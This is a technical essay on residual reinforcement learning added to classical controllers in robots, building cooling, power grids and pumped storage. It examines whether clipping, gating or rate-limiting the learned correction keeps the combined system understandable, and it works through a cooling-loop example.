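# Residual learning on classical controllers, and whether limiting the learned part limits opacity

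## Classical controllers, learned corrections and the claim to be tested

Residual learning adds machine learning to a control system that already works. Engineers keep the existing controller, called the base controller, whose logic they can read and which could run the machine alone. They add the output of a trained model, usually a neural network, to the base controller's command, and the machine receives the sum. The model's output is the learned correction, also called the residual because it covers what the base controller leaves undone. Many designs also clip the correction, which means capping its size to limit how far it can move the command.

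Experiments on robot arms and heating systems show that such corrections often improve performance. The dispute is over whether the combined system remains understandable. Most of the command still comes from a controller that people understand, so defenders of the design argue that most of the behaviour stays understandable too, and that after a failure engineers can work out what happened. Sceptics reply that the learned part matters in the rare situations where the base controller falls short, and that these are the situations people most need explained.

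### Controllers that people can read

A controller takes a measurement from a machine or process (the "plant"), compares it with a desired value (the "setpoint"), and issues a command that should reduce the difference. The plant responds, a sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle, called feedback, repeats. In a server hall, for example, a sensor reads the air temperature and the controller turns the cooling up or down.

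Rule-based control is the simplest version. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019) gives the example of a thermostat, which switches heating or cooling on when the temperature crosses a threshold the user has set. Anyone can read such a rule, but the designer has to pick the thresholds by hand, and they may not minimize energy use.

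A PID controller works from the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and adds up three terms:

u = K_p × (present error) + K_i × (error accumulated over time) + K_d × (rate of change of the error)

The proportional term reacts to the current error, the integral term keeps growing while an error persists, and the derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing. Each gain K has a unit and a plain meaning. If the cooling command jumps, an engineer can split it into its terms and see which one jumped. Many industrial loops leave out the derivative term, which makes them PI controllers. Their weakness is that the gains suit the conditions under which someone tuned them. *Combined proportional plus integral (PI) and neural network (nN) controller* (Hittle, Anderson and colleagues, 2003), a patent application, describes how a PI controller on a heating coil becomes sluggish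 when the coil's sensitivity differs from what it was at tuning.

At every step, a model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to simulate possible sequences of commands a short way into the future. It selects the sequence with the lowest cost under a stated formula, sends only the first command and repeats the process with new measurements. It is harder to read than a PID loop because an optimisation produces the command, but an engineer can still inspect the model, the cost formula and the predicted path.

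### Reinforcement learning and opacity

Reinforcement learning does not require the designer to supply a formula. A program called the agent tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards those that brought higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network* stresses that the agent makes no assumption about the system it controls. Training produces a policy, which maps the measured state to a command.

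One widely used method is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When the action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, the method moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the step, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q. A table can hold the estimates if there are few states, but it becomes unmanageable with continuous measurements such as temperature. Researchers then replace it with a neural network, as Mason and Grijalva explain.

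The network is the source of opacity, the inability of engineers or operators to say why a controller gave a command or what it will do next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2019) used a proportional controller for a robot arm, with three gains, 1, 1 and 0.3, one for each direction of movement. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) trained networks for robot arms with three layers of 256 units, which comes to about 140,000 adjustable numbers for the task of pushing a block across a table. None of those numbers has a unit or a meaning of its own. Training set them to whatever values earned reward, and a great many of them contribute to each command.

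Kretchmar's doctoral thesis, *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (2000), called the mathematical analysis of such networks inside a control loop mostly intractable, but developed a way to prove that the loop remains stable. An operator could not use such a proof to find out why the controller opened a valve.

### The additive law and where it came from

The law that joins the two parts is short:

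u = base(s) + correction(s)

where s is the measured state and u the command that reaches the actuator. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trace the idea of a learned correction on a fixed controller back to a method of 1988 called feedback error learning.

The precursor in buildings dates from 1996, when Charles Anderson and colleagues at Colorado State University used Q-learning to adjust the output of a heating coil's PI controller, aiming for better temperature control. A heating coil is a bank of hot-water tubes that warms a stream of air. Mason and Grijalva count this as the first use of reinforcement learning in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and report that the combination did better than the PI controller alone. According to Hittle and colleagues, the agent received the temperature setpoint and the temperatures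 and flow rates of the air and water, and its output was added directly to the PI controller's. In the 1997 version, the agent trained for 1,000 trials of 500 time steps each, all on a simulated coil.

The group moved on from plain addition. Its patent application describes a network that stays inactive until a setpoint or measurement changes by more than a preselected amount. The network then supplies the steady command it has learned for the new conditions, replacing the integral term the PI controller had built up. Addition had also caused problems elsewhere in the group. A research page at Colorado State University summarises a 2001 master's thesis by Jilin Tu on why one common learning architecture does not work with PI controllers.

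Two teams independently gave the method its present name in 2018. Silver and colleagues wanted to save data. Reinforcement learning from scratch needs enormous numbers of trials on long tasks that give a reward only at the end, whereas a person can often write a passable controller in an afternoon. The base controller's output does not depend on the network's weights, so their training method never has to differentiate the base controller. Any controller will therefore work, even one made of if-then rules. In effect, the base controller becomes part of the environment that the network learns to control. Silver and colleagues also set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so that training begins from exactly the base controller's behaviour.

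They tried this on six simulated manipulation tasks. Five have success rates, which are approximate because they come from learning curves:

| Task | Base controller and its flaw | Base alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Model predictive, with a coarse search | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, but far more data |
| Push a slippery block | Hand-written for five times the friction | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
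| Pick up and place a block | Hand-written, gains set too high | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Hand-written for exact sensors | 0.15 | 0.8 | No real success |
| Drag odd objects over a bumpy table | Hand-written for a plain block on a bare table | 0.55 | Just under 0.8 | No real success |

In the sixth task the base was a model predictive controller with a learned model, and the correction improved on that too. Although the correction started at zero, success dipped early in training before recovering, because the part of the program that scores actions was still poor and pulled the policy away from a decent starting point.

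In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a real robot arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A hand-designed feedback controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and the learned part, which also received the positions of the standing blocks, dealt with contact and friction. When the blocks stood straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, with or without the learned correction. When the team tilted the blocks by up to 20 degrees either way, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction, after about three hours of training. The motive was again to reduce the data needed for training, and also to avoid the danger of an untrained agent moving real hardware erratically.

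In the same paper, Johannink and colleagues added a constant bias to the commands in simulation. Performance collapsed with the hand-designed controller alone but held steady with the learned part, which compensated for the bias. As they point out, this helps against problems such as sensor drift, but it also means that the drift would no longer show in the results.

The connector experiments of Schoettler and colleagues are the simplest case to follow, because the base is a proportional controller, which moves the plug towards the socket in proportion to the remaining distance. On the hardest of three connectors, it succeeded in 52% of 25 attempts. Adding a learned correction based on camera images raised this to 100%. With the socket position off by a millimetre, the correction raised success from 24% to 76%. But a badly trained correction can ruin the result even when the base controller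 is sound. With a different training algorithm and the same images, success fell from 52% to zero on the hardest connector and from 100% to 52% on an easier one.

All three papers keep the base controller to speed up learning and make exploration safer, not to keep the system readable. Later work moved further from readability. *Res-HIL* (2026) lists several successors in which the base is a neural network trained on demonstrations, so both the base and the correction are opaque. Such studies can show how corrections behave, but they cannot show that a readable base keeps a system readable.

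### Four premises

The case for readability therefore has to be put together from remarks that researchers made while arguing for something else. It needs four premises:

1. The correction is small beside the base command.
2. A small correction changes the system's behaviour only a little, and this holds in edge cases too: rare operating conditions near a limit, a threshold or the border of the training data.
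3. Records of the two parts show what went wrong.
4. The base controller can take over alone.

Kretchmar asserts the first and the last. In the thesis, the network "adds small adjustments to the control signal", and if it fails, operators can turn it off without greatly affecting the system. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) makes a similar claim about size, that the baseline handles most of the dynamics and the learned policy handles only what the model misses.

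*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) partly states the second premise. A gate, a factor between 0 and 1, scales down its correction, and the paper describes the correction as non-interfering while the base works within its normal range. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety or stability, and its base is a learned policy. Its statement also covers only normal operation, which is the easy half of the premise. The argument depends on the half about edge cases too, and that half mostly goes unstated.

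The premise about records has the least published support. *Robust Learning Control with Application to HVAC Systems*, an undated set of slides by Anderson, Hittle and Young, lists "comparatively easy to understand" among the advantages of their combined controller. They were describing the later controller, which has a small network trained to predict a steady-state command. A person can check that prediction against the plant. It is unclear whether a correction trained by reinforcement learning would be as easy to understand.

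Some of the premises could hold even if others fail. If small corrections can have large effects, keeping the correction small is of little use. But the ability to fall back on the base controller would be useful even if nobody could learn anything from the logs.

### The sceptic's reply in outline

The sceptic's complaint about size is that a correction with a small average may be close to zero for months and large for ten minutes. Training pushes corrections towards that pattern. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes residual learning as learning only the additional control that the base policy's remaining failures require, and its method restricts when the correction is active. The dormant network in the heating-coil patent applies the same logic to a classical base. Silver and colleagues describe a spectrum of bases, from one that is nearly perfect and needs touching up,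 to one so poor that its commands are merely "hints", and they never promised that the correction would be small.

The learned correction can cancel the base command entirely. Guo and colleagues prove this for imitation training, where the network learns from a human operator who occasionally takes over. Let h be the operator's command, b the base command and r the correction. The target for r is h − b, so the network's error is r − (h − b), which equals (b + r) − h, the error of the whole command. If the network receives b as an input, learning the correction is therefore the same problem as learning the operator's full command from scratch, and the perfect solution subtracts b out. The log would still show sensible base commands, but they would have no influence on the machine.

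Guo and colleagues address this by withholding the base command from the network. That works for them because their base is a large robot model whose output a small network cannot easily reproduce. It looks less promising for a proportional controller, since any network that receives the temperature can compute the base command from it. Clipping helps more here because a correction cannot cancel a base command larger than the clipping limit.

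The experiments that support the first premise also count against the second. In the block-insertion task, the learned behaviour consisted of small, consistent nudges, yet it raised the number of successes from 2 in 20 to 15. Small corrections would not be worth installing if they changed little. A defender can answer that these changes were improvements, and that what matters is how much harm a correction of the same size could do when the network is wrong. That seems the right question, but comparing magnitudes is not enough to answer it. Johannink and colleagues are careful to say that their hand-designed controller is stable if one neglects the learned part. The slides of Anderson and colleagues report periods of instability in simulation while an unconstrained agent was learning, though it performed well in the end. *Temporal Attention* mentions earlier work on robot arms with many joints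 in which a shield, a filter that checks the learned part's commands for stability, reached an activation rate of about 70%.

A log can separate the two controllers' commands at any instant, but both act on the same plant. The network's correction a minute ago helped produce the temperature to which the base controller is responding now, so a base command that looks correct may be a reaction to an earlier mistake by the network. Johannink and colleagues faced the same coupling when designing their system. They could not treat the two controllers' objectives as independent, because the arm moves the blocks.

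The last premise is the most practical of the four, and the sceptic grants that a switch to turn off the learned correction is easy to fit. But the base controller may work badly at the moment somebody needs the switch. With the blocks tilted, turning off the correction would have left a controller that succeeded one time in ten. The base controller may also have to take over from a state that it would never have reached by itself.

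### A cooling loop to work with

A cooling loop for a server hall is simple enough to check these arguments by hand. Its temperature follows

T dx/dt = −x − k u + d

where x is the hall's temperature in degrees above the setpoint and u is the change in the cooling command, in percentage points, from its normal level of 85%. The time constant T is 10 minutes, which sets how quickly the hall responds. The sensitivity k is 0.2 degrees per point: one extra point of cooling, held for long enough, lowers the temperature by 0.2 degrees if nothing else changes. The last term, d, stands for disturbances such as a surge in computing load or a hot afternoon. It is in degrees too, and gives the level at which x would settle if nobody touched the cooling.

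The base controller is proportional, with a gain of 20 points per degree. Half a degree too warm therefore calls for 10 more points of cooling, or 95% in all. A network supplies the correction r, perhaps from extra measurements such as server load and outdoor temperature, and a clip keeps it within 10 points either way. Its authority, meaning how far it may move the command, is thus a tenth of the actuator's range in each direction. Together:

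u = 20x + r, with r between −10 and +10

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out pipe delays and uneven airflow. As in real equipment, the cooling cannot run above 100%, so u cannot exceed +15 points, even if the two parts add up to more.

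## Ways to limit a learned correction, and how large a useful one is

The case for readability assumes that the correction is small beside the base command. Whether it counts as small depends on the comparison. In the cooling loop, the 10-point clip is small next to a normal cooling level of 85%, but it equals what the base controller adds when the hall is half a degree too warm. Engineers who limit corrections have chosen quite different comparisons.

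### Five kinds of limit

The cooling loop uses a fixed box, which keeps the correction r within a constant δ on either side of zero:

−δ ≤ r ≤ δ

Programmers usually build the box by passing the network's raw output through tanh, a function that maps any number to the range between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by δ. Because tanh never quite reaches 1, Ishihara, Hazama and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Wind Resistance Performance of Cascaded PID Controlled Quadcopters*, stretched the output a little past the box and then clipped it, so that the network could use the full range. Their base controller holds a quadcopter in position with a cascade of PID loops, each of which sets the target for the next. The correction can change the thrust by up to 0.25 and each of three turning torques by up to 0.1, in the controller's own units.

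In simulated gusts of 20 metres per second, the correction cut the spread of the position error by 45% to 63%, depending on the direction. The benefit held when the quadcopter's mass ranged from half to one and a half times the original. The network has fewer than 3,000 adjustable numbers. It updates its output ten times a second, while the PID loops run 100 to 1,000 times a second, so the base controller still does the fast stabilising.

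A second kind of limit grants the correction a share of the base command b:

|r| ≤ α |b|

If the fraction α is below 1, the correction can never reverse the direction of the base command. In the cooling loop, α = 0.5 would keep the total between 10 and 30 points per degree of error, so the network could only raise or lower the proportional gain within that range, which an engineer can reason about. But the correction is zero whenever the base command is zero. If the computing load jumps while the hall is still at its setpoint, the network cannot respond, even if it predicted the jump. The limit also depends on where the command scale starts. At the setpoint, the base command is 0 if measured from the normal level but 85 if measured from no cooling. In the second case the correction could reach 42.5 points, which is too large to constrain the network much.

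A cap on the sum restricts what the machine receives:

u = clip(b + r, u_min, u_max)

Every actuator already imposes a cap of this kind, as the cooling does at 100%. The cap doesn't limit the learned share, and near its edge it cuts off corrections towards the edge but not corrections away from it. When the base controller already asks for 14 of the 15 points available, a correction of +10 adds only one point, while a correction of −10 subtracts all ten.

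In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion*, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026) applied such a cap to each step of a robot arm pushing a book into a gap on a shelf. The base controller works from the geometry of the gap. A full-size correction shifts the book by 2 mm forwards, 1 mm sideways or 1.5 mm vertically, and turns it by about a third of a degree. On the real arm, the correction raised success from 8 of 30 attempts to 19 of 30. The arm takes 20 steps a second, so the forward corrections could in principle total 40 mm in one second, and the book starts only roughly 30 mm from the shelf. The cap therefore limits how fast the corrections can move the book rather than how far. The network also decides when the gripper releases the book, and the cap does not limit that decision.

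Rate limits restrict how fast a command may change:

|u(t) − u(t − Δt)| ≤ R Δt

Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. Guide vanes regulate the flow and can move by at most 0.4% of their range per second. In one version of the design, the learned correction can shift the vanes by up to 5% of their range, so a full correction takes 12.5 seconds. The rate limit applies to the sum of the base controller's command and the correction, so the base controller also needs 12.5 seconds to undo a full correction that was wrong. Kwon and colleagues also smooth the network's output by moving the smoothed value 35% of the way towards the latest output each second, so a sudden jump takes about seven seconds to come through almost in full. Smoothing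 prevents jolts but does not reduce the correction's final size.

The fifth kind is a gate, which multiplies the correction by a factor g:

u = b + g r, with g between 0 and 1

Designs differ in what opens the gate on the learned correction. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), whose base is a learned policy, the correction's authority depends on how well the system is tracking its target. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* multiplies its gate by a confidence factor, so low-confidence corrections shrink. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) closes the gate completely in a region around the target, where only a certified controller acts. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) achieves a similar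 effect with a limit, derived from a stability proof, that shrinks to zero near the target.

A gate can also compare predictions made with and without the correction. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a battery and a supercapacitor that smooth the power an AI data centre draws from the grid. At each step, a model predicts how much fluctuation will reach the grid under the corrected command and under the base command. If the corrected command is predicted to do worse by more than a set tolerance, the system sends the base command instead. The prediction covers only one step, a hundredth of a second, so a correction that slowly drained the supercapacitor could pass the check every time. The paper states that the check does not guarantee the limits on power, ramp rate or stored energy.

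If a gate opens when the controller performs poorly, the learned correction is by design small on average but large when something is going wrong, which is the pattern sceptics object to.

A diagram in *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* separates filters that alter the command on its way to the robot from bounds that researchers establish by analysing the closed loop. Only a filter can stop a bad command as it happens, while a bound established by analysis is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

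### Correcting the command or the target

All five limits can apply at different points in the loop. *SwingRL* (2026), a controller for hoisting loads on a cable, adds its correction to the velocity target inside the base controller. The base controller's own gating, saturation and smoothing then act on the sum:

u = G(b + r)

where G stands for those three operations together. The protections that engineers built for the base controller therefore cover the learned part as well, which they would not do if the correction came in after them.

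The network can also adjust the setpoint instead of the command. In the cooling loop, shifting the setpoint by s degrees changes the command to 20(x − s), so lowering the setpoint by half a degree adds 10 points, the same as a full correction to the command. The two methods have different effects once the base controller has an integral term. If the network adds a constant 10 points to the command of a PI controller, the hall cools below its setpoint, and the integral term falls until it has removed exactly 10 points and the temperature has returned to the setpoint. The correction then has no lasting effect, and the integral term reflects a disturbance that does not exist. A setpoint shift does last, because the PI controller drives the temperature to the new value.

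Setpoints are also easier to understand. An operator can judge whether a target of 24 degrees is sensible for a server hall, but can hardly judge an extra 7.3 points of cooling without knowing what else was happening. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials from 2022 in two commercial buildings, run with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The agent received about fifty measurements of plant, weather and load and recommended setpoints, which the existing controllers tracked. It added nothing to the actuator commands themselves. When none of its available actions was safe, it handed control back to the existing sequence of rules. It used 9% less energy than Trane's own rule-based controller on a university campus, and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These are among the few results from real buildings.

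A network can also adjust the base controller's parameters. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* does this for robot arms, after an earlier design that corrected the torques directly. This scheme has fewer parameters than torques to learn, and a short list of linear inequalities defines the permitted settings, so software can check a proposed setting against them.

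Traffic engineers have done the same, perhaps because choosing which movements get a green light is a discrete decision, which leaves little room for a small added correction. Max-pressure control, a standard readable method, compares the queues before and after a junction and gives green to the movement with the greatest imbalance, or pressure. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), some recent designs keep this rule and use reinforcement learning only to tune its switching curve and the weights on the pressures. Others feed the pressures to a neural network that picks the signal. The second group has readable inputs but no readable controller, which is easy to miss because descriptions of both groups mention max-pressure.

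### Starting at zero

Most designers want an untrained correction to do nothing, so You et al., like Silver et al., start with the last layer of the network at zero. *Constrained Policy Optimization* relies on this start for safety, because the initial controller then equals the certified one and is known to be safe.

Only the last layer's weights can start at zero. The network's output is the product of those weights and the activations of the layer before, and training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The last layer can therefore still learn from zero as long as the activations are not zero, but if every weight in the network is zero, no small change to a single weight affects the output and training never starts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, mention this difficulty and use small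 random values between −0.001 and 0.001 in the last layer. They also run the system for a while before the network starts to learn, to keep it from overfitting to a few early examples.

However, starting the correction at zero protects only the first hours of training. After that, its size depends on the limit, on what earns reward, and on any penalty for size. You et al. and, in the book task, Liu, Patamia et al. penalise the square of the correction, which discourages large corrections without ruling them out.

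### The best size in voltage control

The most direct evidence on how large a correction should be comes from electricity distribution. Liu, Guo and colleagues studied networks in which solar panels and similar sources connect through inverters, electronic devices that can also supply or absorb reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it raises or lowers the voltage nearby. The controller must set each device's reactive power to keep voltages within their permitted range and minimize energy losses in the lines.

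The base controller is an optimiser. With a correct model of the lines, it would find the best answer, which the team used as the ideal. In the tests, the base optimiser had a wrong model. On the networks with 33 and 69 buses (the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet), its model set the resistance and reactance of every line at 1.5 times their true values. On the largest network, with 118 buses, the factor was 1.3. Errors like these are realistic, since operators often know their lines only from design documents. A neural network then learned a correction to the optimiser's output over 300 simulated days.

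Liu, Guo and colleagues varied the limit in ten steps. Their simulations define it as

δ = λ × (maximum − minimum) / 2, with λ = 0.1, 0.2, … 1.0

so λ is a share of half the device's range. (The method section of the same paper leaves out the division by two, which would make every limit twice as large.) For a device that runs from −2 to +2 units of reactive power, λ = 0.6 allows a correction of 1.2 units either way.

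On the two smaller networks, the reward rose steadily until the limit reached about 0.6, then fell. On the largest, it peaked at a limit of about 0.3. These best limits were about 30% and 15% of the full range in each direction. The cooling loop's 10% clip would have been too tight for all three networks.

Liu, Guo and colleagues explain the two sides of the peak differently. When the box is smaller than at the peak, the best command lies outside it and the network cannot reach it. When the box is larger, there are more possible corrections to explore, and the part of the program that estimates their value makes larger errors. The decline on the right is therefore a learning problem, not evidence that large corrections were bad for the grid, and a better training method might move the peak to a larger box. Only the rise on the left bears on the premise. The network needed large corrections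 because the optimiser, with its wrong model, was far from the best answer.

The largest network may have done well with a small limit because its base was better, with impedances wrong by 1.3 instead of 1.5. Another possible reason is that it has ten devices to coordinate, while the others have four and five, and a wide search gets harder with every added device. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

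The gains are easy to misread. The paper describes the remaining error, meaning the gap to the ideal optimiser, as "reduced" to 44%, 50% and 75% of that of a network that learned without a base. The formulas in the same paper show that these are the reductions themselves. They come in two parts:

| Network | Reduction from adding the base | Further reduction from a tighter limit (λ from 1.0 to 0.5) | Total |
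|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 28% | 16% | 44% |
| 69 buses | 15% | 34% | about 50% |
| 118 buses | 55% | 20% | 75% |

On the 69-bus network, then, the limit contributed more than the base controller did. This is a good reason to limit corrections, but it is separate from readability, and it suggests a moderate limit rather than a small one. Liu, Guo and colleagues remark that some earlier designs gave the correction twice the range of the original command so that it could reach any value. A correction of that size can overrule the base controller everywhere.

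The team then froze the first correction and trained a second one on top, with a limit of 0.2. By the same reading of the figures, this brought the total reductions to 81%, 80% and 78%. Because the limits add up, a first stage of 0.5 and a second of 0.2 can together move the command by 0.7 of the half-range, more than the best single limit on any of the three networks. The second correction's base is already partly learned, so an engineer who checked only the latest limit would underestimate how much of the command came from learned corrections.

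The task is an easy case because the inverters respond quickly and a command at one step does not affect the choices at the next, so the network only has to maximise the immediate reward. The experiment does not test what a correction of this size would do in a loop with delays or momentum.

### Safety while learning against performance afterwards

*Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) applies the second kind of limit to machines with momentum, restricting the correction relative to the base command. Its premise is that industrial controllers are tuned to be robust across many conditions and are therefore not the best in any one of them. The paper uses Lyapunov's theory of stability to prove that a broad class of mechatronic systems stays stable under such corrections. A Lyapunov proof finds a quantity, much like energy, that keeps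 falling as the system moves towards its target. The paper also tests the method on a real slider-crank, the mechanism that turns rotation into a back-and-forth stroke, and examines how the limit affects safety during learning and final performance. *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2023) extends the approach to cascades of controllers.

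Early in training, the network's output is close to random and only the limit restricts how much damage it can do, so a tight limit is better. Once trained, the network can make useful corrections, but the same limit restricts them. One could widen the limit during training, but a stability proof would then have to cover the widest setting.

*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar trade-off on simulated robot tasks. Its base controllers are large neural networks trained on demonstrations, so the results concern the size of the correction, not the controller's readability. Corrections without a limit improved one type of base controller on only three of six tasks and mostly failed with the other, because random exploration drove the robot off course before it ever succeeded, leaving it no reward to learn from. Confining the correction to a fixed box solved much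 of this problem. The team also phased the correction in during early training by applying it at each step with a probability that rose from 0 to 1.

If the box was too small, final performance could suffer, and if it was too large, training took longer. A wide range of sizes in between led to similar final success rates. In the units of the robot's commands, that range was 0.1 to 0.5 for pushing a chair and 0.03 to 0.1 for stacking cubes. This supports the defenders more than the voltage experiment does. On these tasks, a designer who wanted the learned part to be small could have chosen the bottom of the range and given up training time but little success. The two results may differ because the bases fail in different ways. Yuan and colleagues' robots drift off course as small errors build up, and a small correction at the right moment brings them back. The voltage optimiser is always wrong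 by a large amount, so a small correction is not enough.

### Grids, water, buildings and traffic

Residual controllers are less common in infrastructure than in robotics, and most of the infrastructure ones exist only in simulation. The pumped-storage plant of Kwon and colleagues is the most fully described. Electricity markets require such a plant to draw an agreed average power over each five-minute block. A PI controller moves the guide vanes to meet this target, with a feedforward term that sets an opening directly from the required power. The rotor would normally turn at a fixed 50 Hz, but the most efficient speed depends on the power, and running at other speeds wears the machine. The learned network therefore adjusts the speed by up to 4 Hz either way, within a permitted range of 45 to 55 Hz.

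The average distance from the most efficient speed fell from 1.27 Hz to 0.05 Hz in normal operation. An index of wear, which combines power fluctuations, vane movement and lost efficiency, fell by 73% in normal operation and by 56% under a harsher schedule. However, the error in the delivered power rose from 0.19 MW to 0.30 MW in normal operation. Under the harsher schedule it was nearly unchanged, at about 1.2 MW.

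Kwon and colleagues say that the vane controller can always absorb the correction, and their figures make this plausible. At a given vane opening, the flow is proportional to the speed, so a 4 Hz change alters the flow by 8%. At the highest demand in the simulations, 70 MW, the vanes are about 65% open and would have to open to about 70% to compensate. At their maximum rate this takes 14 seconds, a small part of a five-minute block. A plant with its vanes almost fully open could not open them that much further.

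A second version of the controller is designed only to deliver the agreed power. Its network can change the speed by up to 3 Hz and the vanes by up to 5% of their range. Under the harsher schedule, it cut the power error by at least three quarters but increased the wear index by a fifth. In normal operation, power error and wear were both slightly worse than with the PI controller alone.

For the designs that state both an authority and a gain, the figures are:

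| System | Base controller | Authority in each direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control (Liu, Guo and colleagues) | Optimiser with wrong line data | 25% of the range | Gap to the ideal 44% to 75% smaller than with learning alone |
| Pumped storage, to reduce wear (Kwon and colleagues) | PI with feedforward | Speed: 40% of the range | Wear index down 56% to 73% |
| Pumped storage, to deliver power (Kwon and colleagues) | PI with feedforward | Speed: 30%; vanes: 5% | Power error up 14% in normal operation, down about 75% under stress |
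| Quadcopter in wind (Ishihara and colleagues) | Cascade of PID loops | Thrust: 0.25; torques: 0.1 | Spread of position error down 45% to 63% |
| Book insertion (Liu, Patamia and colleagues) | Geometric rules | 1 to 2 mm per step | Success up from 27% to 63% |

The first three rows are simulation results, as are the quadcopter's percentages, although the quadcopter also flew outdoors in winds above 13 metres per second. The design that gives its network the most authority, 40%, also has perhaps the clearest division of labour, since the network controls speed and the PI controller controls flow. How much an operator can follow in that design depends more on this division than on the 40%.

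The speed correction also shows that whether a correction is "small" depends on what it is compared with. Four hertz is 8% of the base command of 50 Hz and 40% of the permitted range. It is also all of the variation in speed, since the base controller never changes the speed.

In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) derive a controller from an optimisation problem. Secondary regulation is the slower layer of control that returns grid frequency to its nominal value after a disturbance. They add neural networks only through a change of variables that, under mild conditions, preserves stability and the final operating point, and they don't clip the networks' output. The networks shape the path to that point, for example how deep the frequency dips. This protects the outcome better than fixed bounds on the correction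 would, but it does not limit how much of the command is learned at any moment.

Apart from the trials with setpoints, *Integrated Data-Driven Framework for Automatic Controller Tuning* is the building study closest to the cooling loop. It tunes a PID controller for the water circuit of a heating and cooling system, then trains a policy on top of it to handle setpoint changes that the tuning did not cover. The reward includes a term for settling at the setpoint, because neighbouring loops can disturb one another. The tests used a realistic simulation of the circuit.

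The other frequency design, the data-centre storage of You and colleagues, is the most informative about what a correction does inside its limit. Its base controller is a readable rule that uses a filter to split the fluctuation into a slow part for the battery and a fast part for the supercapacitor. The correction has a separate limit for each device, and the sum of rule and correction is capped at 30 MW for the battery and 15 MW for the supercapacitor. In a simulated grid with seven data centres, the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator was 15.1 millihertz with no storage and 1.3 millihertz with the full design, so much of the reduction comes from the hardware and the rule. The learned correction also received an exact preview of the load for the next 0.64 seconds, which a real data centre could only forecast.

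With that preview, the corrections were modest for most of the run and concentrated at the moments when a computing job started, stopped or changed phase. At those moments the filter lags behind the load, and the rule alone leaves the largest errors. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that only a few critical states needed adjustment on their robots.

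## What a limit on the command guarantees about the system

Clipping restricts what the network can add to the command, but operators care about what the machine does as a result. The second premise in the case for readability is that a small correction changes the machine's behaviour only slightly. A short calculation supports this for the cooling loop in ordinary operation, away from limits and thresholds. The same reasoning fails for some other machines, including a simple robot arm.

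### Ten points of cooling

Suppose the network goes wrong and holds its correction at −10 points, the least cooling the clip allows. Putting u = 20x + r into the equation for the hall gives

T dx/dt = −x − 0.2 (20x + r) + d = −5x − 0.2r + d

With no disturbance, the temperature stops changing when 5x = −0.2r, which is at

x = 0.2 × 10 / 5 = 0.4 degrees

Without the base controller, the same correction would warm the hall by 0.2 × 10 = 2 degrees. The base controller's feedback limits the warming, because once the hall is 0.4 degrees too warm, the controller adds 8 points of cooling and only 2 of the 10 points are still missing.

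Even a correction that changes over time can shift the hall's temperature by at most 0.4 degrees. Let Δ be the gap between the hall's temperature and what it would have been under the base controller alone, with the same disturbances. The disturbances cancel, leaving T dΔ/dt = −5Δ − 0.2r. When Δ reaches 0.4, the first term is −2 and the second is at most +2, so Δ cannot grow further. This bound holds even if the network outputs noise or someone trained it to do damage, provided the cooling can still increase or decrease as needed.

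In a linear loop like this one, the limit on the correction caps the network's possible benefit and its possible harm at the same amount. A surge in computing load with d = 2 leaves the hall 0.4 degrees too warm under the base controller, and a correction of +10 points removes exactly that error.

The bound depends on the base controller as well as the clip. With a proportional gain K, it is 0.2 × 10 / (1 + 0.2K), so lowering the gain from 20 to 5 points per degree raises the bound from 0.4 degrees to 1 degree. To keep the network's effect within 0.1 degrees at the original gain, the clip must be no more than 2.5 points.

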